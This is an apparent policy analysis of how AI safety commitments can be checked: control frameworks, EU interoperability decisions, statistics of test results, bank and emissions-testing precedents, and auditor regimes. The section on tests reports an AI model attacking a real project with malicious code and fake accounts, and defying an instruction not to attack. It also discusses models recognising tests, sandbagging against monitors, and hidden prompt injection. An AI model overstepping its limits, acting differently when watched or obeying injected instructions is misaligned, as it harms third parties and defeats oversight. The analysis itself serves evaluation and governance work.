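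Alternatively, the company could translate its promises into a control framework, a list of specific, checkable requirements called controls. The company starts with an objective, such as keeping a model's safety case (the argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release. It then identifies or designs controls that support the objective, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. Banks and technology companies already use this method, so there are reviewers with experience of it. It also makes failures easier to fix, because the company learns which control it missed. The disadvantages are cost and the risk that rigid controls will prevent a company from responding to a new danger.

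The reviewer could instead rate the maturity of the company's processes, usually on a five-level scale. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. A company with little or no forecasting is at level 1. At level 2, it forecasts regularly, following a documented process. At level 3, which is often the target, it does so consistently, and managers fully integrate the forecasts into their decisions. Level 4 also requires the company to track its accuracy, and level 5 requires it to consistently match the best forecasters.

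Rating a company's processes is useful when nobody yet knows the right answer, as with long-range autonomy. A reviewer could have found OpenAI's testing immature without deciding how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. But a company with excellent processes could still release a dangerous model. Organisations also rarely use maturity ratings to assess compliance, and the method is expensive to set up and maintain.

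Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers grade the framework as written in a minimal review, and use a control framework for anything more ambitious. A control framework would probably have prevented most of the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI would have had to decide what its promise meant before it had a finished model to release.

### From one sentence to five controls

OpenAI's framework has a disputed provision to "require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A company would have to decide a great deal to turn this into criteria that can be checked. The table gives one possible set of criteria, with invented numbers.

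| Control | Evidence | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates each new model's hacking ability before wide internal use | Dated capability report and access logs | OpenAI completed the rating before more than 100 employees had access |
| OpenAI limits access to a High model until it approves the safeguards | Access logs and the dated approval | No more than 100 employees had access before approval |
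| A Safeguards Report covers the risks, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and the limitations | The report and records of the internal review | The report covers all four subjects and addresses this model |
| Monitoring stops harmful actions before they take effect | A trial in which the reviewer stages 50 attempts to disable monitoring or copy the model | The system stops at least 48 attempts |
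| OpenAI waives the safeguards for limited autonomy only on the basis of a test | Test results and a threshold that OpenAI recorded before testing | The model scored below the threshold; without a valid test, OpenAI grants no waiver |

Under these controls, OpenAI could not have exempted GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI had no robust test or threshold for autonomy. OpenAI would probably also have failed the monitoring trial, because its system reviewed actions after they happened and so could not stop them. The reviewer would need the access logs to decide whether OpenAI had exceeded the limit on internal use.

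The original sentence contains almost nothing that makes these controls strict. OpenAI could have set the limit at 5,000 employees instead of 100, or accepted its own experts' opinion as proof of limited autonomy, and GPT-5.3-Codex might then have passed. The employee limit is also a poor measure of scale if one employee can run thousands of copies of a model. A reviewer who tests only whether OpenAI met its controls would miss all of this.

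This problem affects control frameworks in general. Homewood and colleagues would let the company, or a firm it hires, design the controls and include existing ones. A company could therefore choose controls it knows it will pass. Their mock example lists five controls for keeping a safety case accurate: two designated monitors, an escalation protocol, a system for sorting user feedback, a quarterly review of threats, and a meeting after each release. A company could do all five and still have an inaccurate safety case, because none tests the safety case against how the model behaves.

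The reviewer should therefore also check whether the controls, taken together, would fulfil the original promise. This is partly an adequacy review, but it is hard to avoid. Publishing the controls would also help, because outsiders could then object to a weak limit before the company relies on it.

### Scoring what companies have written

A control framework is easier to build if the company's promises are already specific. Stelling and colleagues, whose low overall scores show how rarely this is so, tried to measure which commitments were missing. They weighted their 65 criteria and grouped them into four areas:

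- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds known and unknown dangers, and how it models the way they could cause harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept, and how it translates that into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company publishes.

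Some of the criteria call for a pair of thresholds, one for danger and one for protection. For example, a company might promise that if a model completes half of a set of simulated cyberattacks, its monitoring must detect 99% of attempted misuse. The company should also explain why that level of detection would keep the risk within the company's own limit. A reviewer could turn such a promise into controls with little guesswork.

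Stelling and colleagues scored each of the 12 companies on every criterion, which produced 780 scores. They published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score, so a company can identify the exact judgement it disputes. Anthropic had the highest overall score and Cohere had the lowest, at 8%.

| Area | Median company | Best existing practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
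| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap between the two columns is widest for governance, perhaps because companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk do not exist yet. Even so, most companies had copied little. Only Anthropic described something close to a dedicated executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most also scored near zero for committing to look for previously unidentified dangers.

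The scores measure what a company has written, not what it does. A company that promises to appoint a risk officer earns credit even if it never appoints one, and a company that already employs one earns nothing if it doesn't mention it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would not change OpenAI's score, because the framework's text was the same before and after the release. Stelling and colleagues also warn that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring required subjective judgement. A high score therefore gives outsiders more to check but does not mean the company is safer.

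Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own practice than for helping outsiders hold them to account. Legislators in California and New York nevertheless chose the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, without giving an official the power to fill in what the companies had left out.

### When the regulator supplies the detail

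If California had such a power, an official could have told OpenAI in 2025 which reading of its table applied. The Digital Markets Act gives the European Commission this kind of power by letting it issue specification decisions.

The Commission has six months to reach a decision and publishes draft measures for comment during that time. It cannot impose a fine in these proceedings, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. But once the measures are in force, the Commission can enforce them, and they are much more definite than the general obligation.

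Apple and Google have both received specification decisions about interoperability. The Act requires them to give other companies free and effective access to the operating system features that their own products use. They may restrict this access only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the system's integrity.

#### Apple in 2025

The Apple decision of March 2025 concerned devices that connect to iPhones, such as headphones and watches. The Commission refused to let Apple decide which companies could benefit. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), the Commission reasoned that whether Apple trusts another company is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. It warned that "absent verifiability, the gatekeeper retains broad discretion to abuse its power". It also distinguished the integrity of the operating system from wider concerns about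 security and privacy, which legislators had considered and rejected as grounds for restricting access.

#### Google in 2026

On 16 July 2026, the Commission issued two decisions addressed to Google. One concerns the search data that Google must share with other search engines, and includes a formula for the price. Anyone with the right figures can use the formula to check Google's price, which leaves much less to argue about than a duty to charge a fair price would.

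The other decision concerns AI assistants on Android phones. Google's assistant, Gemini, can respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while rival assistants mostly cannot. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals. Google has until 1 August 2027 to do so, with an extra year for the feature that lets several assistants listen for their own spoken commands at the same time.

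For five of the features, Google may admit only assistants that meet certain standards of privacy, security and integrity. These features let an assistant:

- search data that apps store on the phone
- follow what the user is doing and make suggestions
- perform tasks that other apps offer to assistants
- operate apps by imitating the user
- change the phone's settings

Google will write the detailed conditions and run the certification programme. Independent bodies can also certify assistants, but Wolters Kluwer notes that Google approves those bodies, can revoke a certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of severe and immediate harm to users.

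#### A documented interface and a "hardened" assistant

An application programming interface, or API, is a documented way for one program to request something from another. Suppose Google publishes an API that lets an assistant add an event to the user's calendar. A rival developer can send the request, check whether the event appears and how long that takes, and compare the result with Google's documentation. If the request fails, the developer can send the Commission a record that lets officials reproduce the failure. Neither the developer nor the officials need to know why Google built the API as it did.

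Google may also require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", the dangers that arise when an AI system can act for its user. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page telling the assistant to forward the user's emails. An assistant might resist 95 of 100 such attacks. Whether that is adequate depends on how clever the attacks were, how much damage the other five could do, and perhaps how well Gemini performs. Google benefits commercially if the assistant's developer fails, and if Google rejects the assistant, the developer can repeat the attacks but cannot prove from the results alone that Google was wrong.

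The Commission's final measures also rely less on APIs. Its draft required Google to create or open an API so that rival developers could supply the software that recognises their assistants' spoken commands. The final text requires Google to give them "the ability" to supply it, by any technical means. Google must still document its solutions, let developers test them, and make them as effective as the ones it uses itself. But the Commission may now have to test how two assistants behave, whereas under the draft it could have looked for a particular interface.

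#### The case for flexibility

An assistant that can operate other apps could spend the user's money or send private messages to strangers. Faulty headphones can do much less damage, so the Commission had a good reason to allow stricter conditions than it had allowed for Apple. A fixed list of security tests would also become outdated as attackers found new methods, so an assistant could pass them and still be easy to hijack.

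The same reasoning applies to the interfaces. If the Commission specified an exact API, Google could build it, leave it unchanged, and give Gemini something better. A duty to provide equally effective access still applies when the technology changes. The Commission says Google must give rivals new functions of the 11 features at the same time as its own services get them. It also bars Google from adding commercial conditions, and requires it to use criteria that are "transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory" and to decide each application within four weeks.

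Gallagher reports that the policy writer Dean Ball, for similar reasons, sees SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules as arguably a strength. Gallagher accepts that policymakers should perhaps not write technical standards, but does not think companies should write the ones that bind them. In American accounting, an independent expert board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision, and Gallagher would like something comparable for AI.

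#### The case against it

Wolters Kluwer objects that the five restricted features are almost exactly those that matter most to a competing assistant. Without them, an assistant can answer questions but cannot do much for its user, so Google will decide who can compete properly with Gemini. The conditions also depend partly on trust, a criterion the Commission had told Apple was too subjective. For instance, Google can ask whether a developer "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities".

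Human reviewers will have to apply such criteria, and Wolters Kluwer expects reviewers to be slower and less consistent than an automatic check. The Commission would then have to review their judgements with limited staff. Outsiders will also have less information to help the Commission, because the final decision requires Google to publish only its final report on each feature. The draft decision would also have required Google to publish its initial, monthly, pre-release and half-yearly reports.

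Wolters Kluwer calls the arrangement enforced self-regulation, but it lacks the advance approval that Braithwaite wanted. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and consult the Commission and other companies before issuing the final version by 1 May. The Commission can object during the consultation, but Google does not need its approval.

The critics have good reason to worry about Google's conflict of interest, but it can be addressed without dropping the security conditions. Google could define "adequately hardened" through a published set of attacks, with a required success rate and a procedure for adding new ones. If it had to put Gemini through the same tests and publish the results, a rejected developer could compare its own results with Gemini's, and Google could not demand much more of its rivals than of itself. Keeping some attacks secret would stop developers from preparing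 only for those they had seen, and an independent certifier could run the secret attacks so that Google would not control the result.

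## Testing the system instead of reading the report

A published test with a required score makes clear what counts as a pass. But a regulator that only reads the score still relies on the firm to have chosen a test that detects the danger and to have run it properly. To learn more, the regulator needs someone other than the firm to test the system or look at what happened once people used it.

### Three ways to check a claim

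Suppose a developer reports that in a test its model refused all 3,000 requests for help with biological weapons, and predicts that after release the model will help with fewer than one such request in a thousand. To check these claims, an outsider could send the model the same 3,000 requests, send it new ones, or examine how it responded to real users after release.

Repeating the firm's test shows whether the reported result is real. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this replication and treats it as a form of "confirmation". It notes that replication often uncovers mistakes in how the firm ran the test, biased scoring, or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. The firm's report would leave out any of these problems that the firm had not noticed. To repeat the test, an outside tester needs almost the same version of the model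 and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which are often hard to get. A model's scores also vary from run to run, so a second score of 73% instead of 75% does not show that anyone made a mistake.

Repeating a test preserves every weakness in its design. If all 3,000 requests were blunt and in English, an outsider who repeats them will get the same reassuring result.

An outsider can find weaknesses in a developer's safety claim by testing it in a different way. Such tests measure what the Frontier Model Forum calls "robustness". The tester might build up to a dangerous request over a long conversation, or use an unusual notation for a chemical. According to the forum, these tests show that safety training often makes only shallow changes to a model and leaves harmful abilities accessible.

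A different test can also change the estimate of what a model can do. Developers usually limit how much computing a model may use on a task. *Updates on AISI's work* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that raising these limits changes the measured ability. A developer that wanted its model to stay below a danger threshold could therefore choose a low limit and report the result truthfully. But the result of a different test depends on the tester's skill, so if one tester fails to break the safeguards, a better one might still succeed.

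In the forum's remaining category, "supplementation", outside experts help the developer design or run its own tests. This may improve the tests, but it is not an independent check. When a developer's transparency report mentions outside evaluators, readers should find out which kind of work the evaluators did.

None of the forum's categories covers comparing predictions with later outcomes. This comparison can reveal failures in situations nobody thought to test. But it comes too late for the people those failures harmed, and it works only if the firm made a definite prediction. Safety frameworks rarely contain numerical estimates of risk, so regulators often have no prediction to compare with the outcome.

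### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut for the 95% upper bound the "rule of three". With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would be clean.

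| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at ten million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. Whether 10,000 failures a day would be acceptable depends on what a failure is. That many might be tolerable if each failure is a clumsy answer, but not if each one gives someone working instructions for a weapon.

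#### Whether the trials resemble real use

The calculation assumes the trials are independent. If a developer produced its 3,000 requests by rewording each of 30 questions 100 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, which would give a bound of about 10%.

It also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from someone trying to cause harm, and the safeguards fail in half of those cases. At ten million uses a day, the safeguards would fail 500 times a day. Yet a random sample of 3,000 uses would have about a 74% chance of containing no hostile request at all, and the system would probably pass.

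Testers can get a much stronger result from the same number of trials by concentrating on hostile requests, but only if they attack as skilfully as real attackers do. If 3,000 hostile requests produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate for such requests is 0.1%. At 1,000 hostile requests a day, that allows about one failure a day. Real attackers can also keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

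A clean test result applies only to the system the testers examined. If the developer later changes the model or its safeguards, that result may no longer apply.

### When banks calculated their own risk

Regulators can avoid relying on unrealistic trials by comparing predictions with outcomes in real use. Banking shows how much this can reveal. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers do not repay. Under Basel II, an international agreement that took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own estimate of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to calculate how much capital the loan required. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed.

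The banking rules were stricter than SB 53 because supervisors had to approve each bank's risk models in advance. A bank also had to show that it had used a model internally for at least three years, and it had to compare the model's predictions with actual defaults every year.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the banks' estimates with what happened to the loans between 2008 and 2012, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted the new approach, mostly large ones. These banks switched one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also estimated default risks for the loans that had not yet switched, although those estimates did not affect how much capital the banks needed.

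A company might borrow from two of these banks, and both would estimate the chance that it would default within a year. Comparing their estimates was useful when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

| | Estimate affected capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
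| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks' default estimates that affected their capital requirements were too low on average in every year of the study. For the same company in the same year, these estimates were 22 to 29% lower than estimates that did not affect the requirements. The error was greatest where it saved banks the most capital. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, they predicted that 0.06% would default, but 0.53% did. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more, if the requirements had reflected actual defaults.

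The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers had to infer the interest rates, and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

Supervisors would have struggled to find this problem by reading about the models. The approved models were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones. Banks might have attracted attention if they had lowered their estimates for existing loans after the switch, but they did not. The error was larger for loans issued after the reform. Supervisors usually examined one model at a time, and a single model may cover too few defaults to distinguish bias from bad luck. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data from all the banks in the same format.

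The results do not prove that banks deliberately misled anyone. A borrower may be most likely to choose the bank with the most optimistic view of it, so risk estimates for new loans could be too low even if every bank is honest. Behn and colleagues think the interest rates are evidence against this being the full explanation. Either way, the banks had less capital to absorb losses than the regulation intended.

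#### How far the comparison applies to AI

An AI developer's risk estimates are harder to check than a bank's. The loans under the new approach produced more than a thousand defaults a year, but an AI regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to test a developer's estimates. A default is also easier to identify than, say, a chatbot's contribution to a crime. And because several banks estimated the risk of the same borrower, their estimates could be compared, while each developer mostly assesses its own models.

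A regulator could still compare predictions about more common events with what actually happens. A developer might predict that its monitoring will detect 99% of attempted misuse, or that nobody will get past its safeguards within a month of release. If a developer's predictions were repeatedly too optimistic, the regulator would have good reason to distrust that developer's estimates of rarer dangers. To do this across the industry, the regulator would need developers to state their predictions in advance and in a common format.

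### Systems that behave differently under test

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the system recognises it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car runs on rollers in a laboratory. The software then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

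A laboratory that repeated the official test would have confirmed Volkswagen's results. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it, and hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described an AI agent it had placed in an isolated test environment. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running the environment and inferred the identity of one of its staff.

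#### The UK investigation

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute gave the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no harm.

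Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. The researchers recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. As they added more, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it resumed its task, it continued the attack in every run they observed. Even after they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

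Several models attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm, so asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0% of runs.

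The later models may have behaved better because Anthropic had made them safer, or because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test for misalignment, while the later models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement was real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause.

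Two models may also get the same score for different reasons. Neither OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if the obstacles were smaller. Even if neither model had recognised the test, finding no failures in 100 independent scenarios would support only the conclusion that the failure rate in similar scenarios is below about 3%.

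#### Good and bad results are not equally informative

A model's suspicions can distort a test in either direction. It may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing it for misalignment, or worse if it thinks nothing around it is real and so expects no consequences. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

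A developer could dismiss any bad result by saying the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat bad behaviour as important evidence in such cases. A model that attacks whenever it believes its target is simulated is dangerous if it reaches that belief too easily. In July, Mythos 5 mistook real people for simulated ones.

Good behaviour deserves more caution when a model suspects it is being tested. Evaluators can report how often the model suspected this, and a regulator could give less weight to a clean result if it did so most of the time. But evaluators learn about these suspicions mainly from the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and the researchers warn that they cannot easily verify either source.

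### Can behavioural tests verify that a model is safe?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), argues that behavioural testing, which observes what a model does but not how it works inside, cannot solve this problem. They say laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has only limited ability to cause a catastrophe. But a model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same results as a model that has none, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

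By the rule of three, running more trials without a failure lowers the upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions, but that bound does not apply elsewhere if the model behaves differently there.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural testing as evidence for some claims, such as that a model is biased or has a particular ability. They object to using clean test results as proof that a model lacks a hidden property.

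#### Whether the argument succeeds

Varied and realistic tests can still catch a model that recognises only some of them, because it will probably fail others. A model that recognised every test and hid its intentions perfectly would escape detection, but Mythos 5 was nothing like that, and ordinary behavioural tests repeatedly exposed its conduct. This case for testing will weaken if models keep getting better at recognising tests.

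The paper's claim about the law is less convincing. SB 53 does not require a developer to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. The paper also wrongly says that SB 53 has no civil penalties. In an appendix, Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these instruments deliberately require a documented process because complete verification is impossible. Their argument applies better to the EU's code of practice, whose signatories must judge the risk of loss of control acceptable before going ahead with a model.

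A regulator may not need to know a model's intentions. A developer can design its safeguards to work even if the model is hostile, an approach known as AI control, and a tester can check whether they do. For example, the tester could instruct a model to sabotage software and measure how often the monitoring stops it. The result does not depend on whether the model would have attempted sabotage on its own.

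Seth and Sankarapu answer that control limits the risk only as long as the safeguards hold, and that it shows nothing about the model itself. They are right, and this matters if someone steals the model and runs it without the safeguards. The model might also deliberately underperform during the test, making the monitoring look stronger than it is. Control replaces a question about the model's goals with one about its capabilities, which is easier to test, but even a test that finds no problems cannot settle it completely.

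#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to examine models' internal workings. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier used to check a model's internal activity for signs of behavior such as deception. They cite an experiment in which probes detected 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

In their proposed trial, a developer would make a specific claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to give detailed instructions for making biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

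- a probe that detects when the model has received such a request
- an experiment showing that refusals drop when someone disables particular parts of the model
- a comparison indicating that these features appeared during safety training

An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three in a secure computing environment, against minimum standards that the developer could not lower, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

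This would be a more demanding kind of replication, with some of the same weaknesses. A probe that detects staged deception may miss real deception, and a developer could train its model to produce the expected internal signals. The three kinds of evidence make this harder but not impossible. The method also needs access that outside testers rarely have. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller experiments are feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set of tests is not yet practical for the largest models.

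One proposal is a voluntary trial instead of a legal requirement. If verifiers cannot reliably reproduce the internal evidence, it would have lawmakers narrow the claims that developers must support.

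## Who audits, who pays and what the auditor certifies

In an independent audit, an outside party formally examines a company and signs a conclusion on whether it complies. The conclusion is useful because the auditor does not work for the company. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. An auditor may therefore lose the client by reporting many problems, or attract new ones by being known as lenient.

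Auditors also have reasons to be honest, since they can damage their reputation or lose their licence if they file a false report. A field experiment in India tested whether those reasons were strong enough to keep auditors honest, and examined what happened when the company no longer chose and paid its auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. At the plants in the study, a private audit firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent its report to the plant and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. A firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

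Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) concluded that auditors often did not take all the measurements they reported. The regulator also believed this, and its review of the reports was mostly a formality.

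The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
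- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of these plants so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very low figure would have attracted attention. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

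About six months after the last audit visit, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. They faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

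Since the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-checks achieve little if plants still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors still win business. Raising the fee also achieves little unless someone re-checks the readings, because the auditor can take both the fee and a bribe.

AI auditors would face the same temptations, but the full set of Indian reforms would be harder to copy. The Indian colleges re-measured the same pollutants and compared them with a limit the state had set. An AI auditor may have to judge whether a developer's testing was "appropriate" under a document the developer wrote, and two honest auditors could disagree. Random assignment also helps less when there are only a few developers and a few qualified auditors. A second team could still re-check the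 factual parts of an audit, such as whether the developer finished a promised test before releasing the model.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The state House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The table sets out the audit clause from the Illinois General Assembly's text.

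| Element | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer | When the auditor must finish |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | Who checks this |
| Independence | Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other | Whether selling the developer other services counts as an interest |
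| Fee | The developer may not make payment depend on the result | Whether a strict auditor gets hired again |
| Access | All "reasonably necessary" materials, without redactions, though the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking | Who decides what is necessary |
| Conclusion | Whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an account of any material deviations | How serious a failure must be |

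The developer selects the auditor without state approval and can change auditors every year. The ban on result-based fees stops a developer from promising a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor that wants next year's contract has much the same incentive to provide one. Illinois lacks two safeguards from Gujarat's old rules, a limit on how long a firm could audit one plant and the threat that dishonest auditors would lose their certification.

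#### What the auditor examines

The audit covers the act's section on frameworks. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote a framework on the required subjects and followed it, published its transparency reports, and sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use. The section also prohibits misleading statements, so the auditor can compare the developer's public statements with its unredacted records. The audit does not have to cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

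The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. This could reveal that the safety team writes good reports but managers ignore them.

The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough. A framework must cover how the developer reviews the adequacy of its own safeguards, but an auditor can confirm that the developer carried out this review without judging whether its conclusion was right. A company with a dangerously high threshold for weapons risks could therefore receive a clean report.

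The act refers auditors to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" for their method. In American accounting, that phrase usually means the standards for auditing financial statements. These contain useful rules on evidence and sampling, but an auditor cannot use them to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability was thorough. No standard audit of safety frameworks exists yet, so the first auditors will largely have to invent one while working for the companies they audit.

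Auditors will also have to interpret developers' frameworks. An auditor examining OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between two readings of one row in a table, and that choice would have determined the audit's result. The act does not specify what an auditor should do when a commitment is unclear.

#### What the state receives

The auditor delivers its report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask to see the report, but the act lets the developer redact that version too. The developer must keep the full report while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards.

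If the auditor finds that a developer's monitoring misses a particular kind of attack, the developer has a good reason to keep the details from the public, since they could help an attacker. That reason is much weaker for the attorney general, who needs the details to decide whether to sue. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes. Officials would probably need an investigation or a lawsuit to get it.

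### The audit duty that California dropped

A draft of SB 53 would have made California the first state to require audits of AI developers. The bill's author agreed in July 2025 to add yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It chose 2030 because people who commented on an earlier state report had warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no agreed standards.

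The draft was better than the Illinois act in some respects. It required the auditor to report any commitment not stated "clearly enough to determine" whether the developer had complied, so a company could not have quietly benefited from vague wording. The auditor also had to send its summary directly to the attorney general and could face a penalty of up to $10,000 for violating the law, whereas Illinois has no penalty for auditors.

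The California draft was weaker in other respects. It would have given the attorney general only a high-level summary, which the public could not have requested, while Illinois requires developers to publish most of the report. California's developers would also have chosen their own auditors.

The law California enacted in September 2025 does not require audits. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that required independent audits, the committee noted, but the amended act does not require yearly audits, according to Morrison Foerster. Developers that operate nationally will need an audit for Illinois anyway, and officials in California and New York can read the published version.

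### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU already requires audits of companies that assess their own risks. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online platforms deal with illegal content and other harms. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms and search engines to identify and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, such as threats to elections or to children. Article 37 requires each of these companies to hire an independent auditor to assess its compliance with the DSA at least once a year. It also sets stricter rules on independence than Illinois does. For example, an auditor may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

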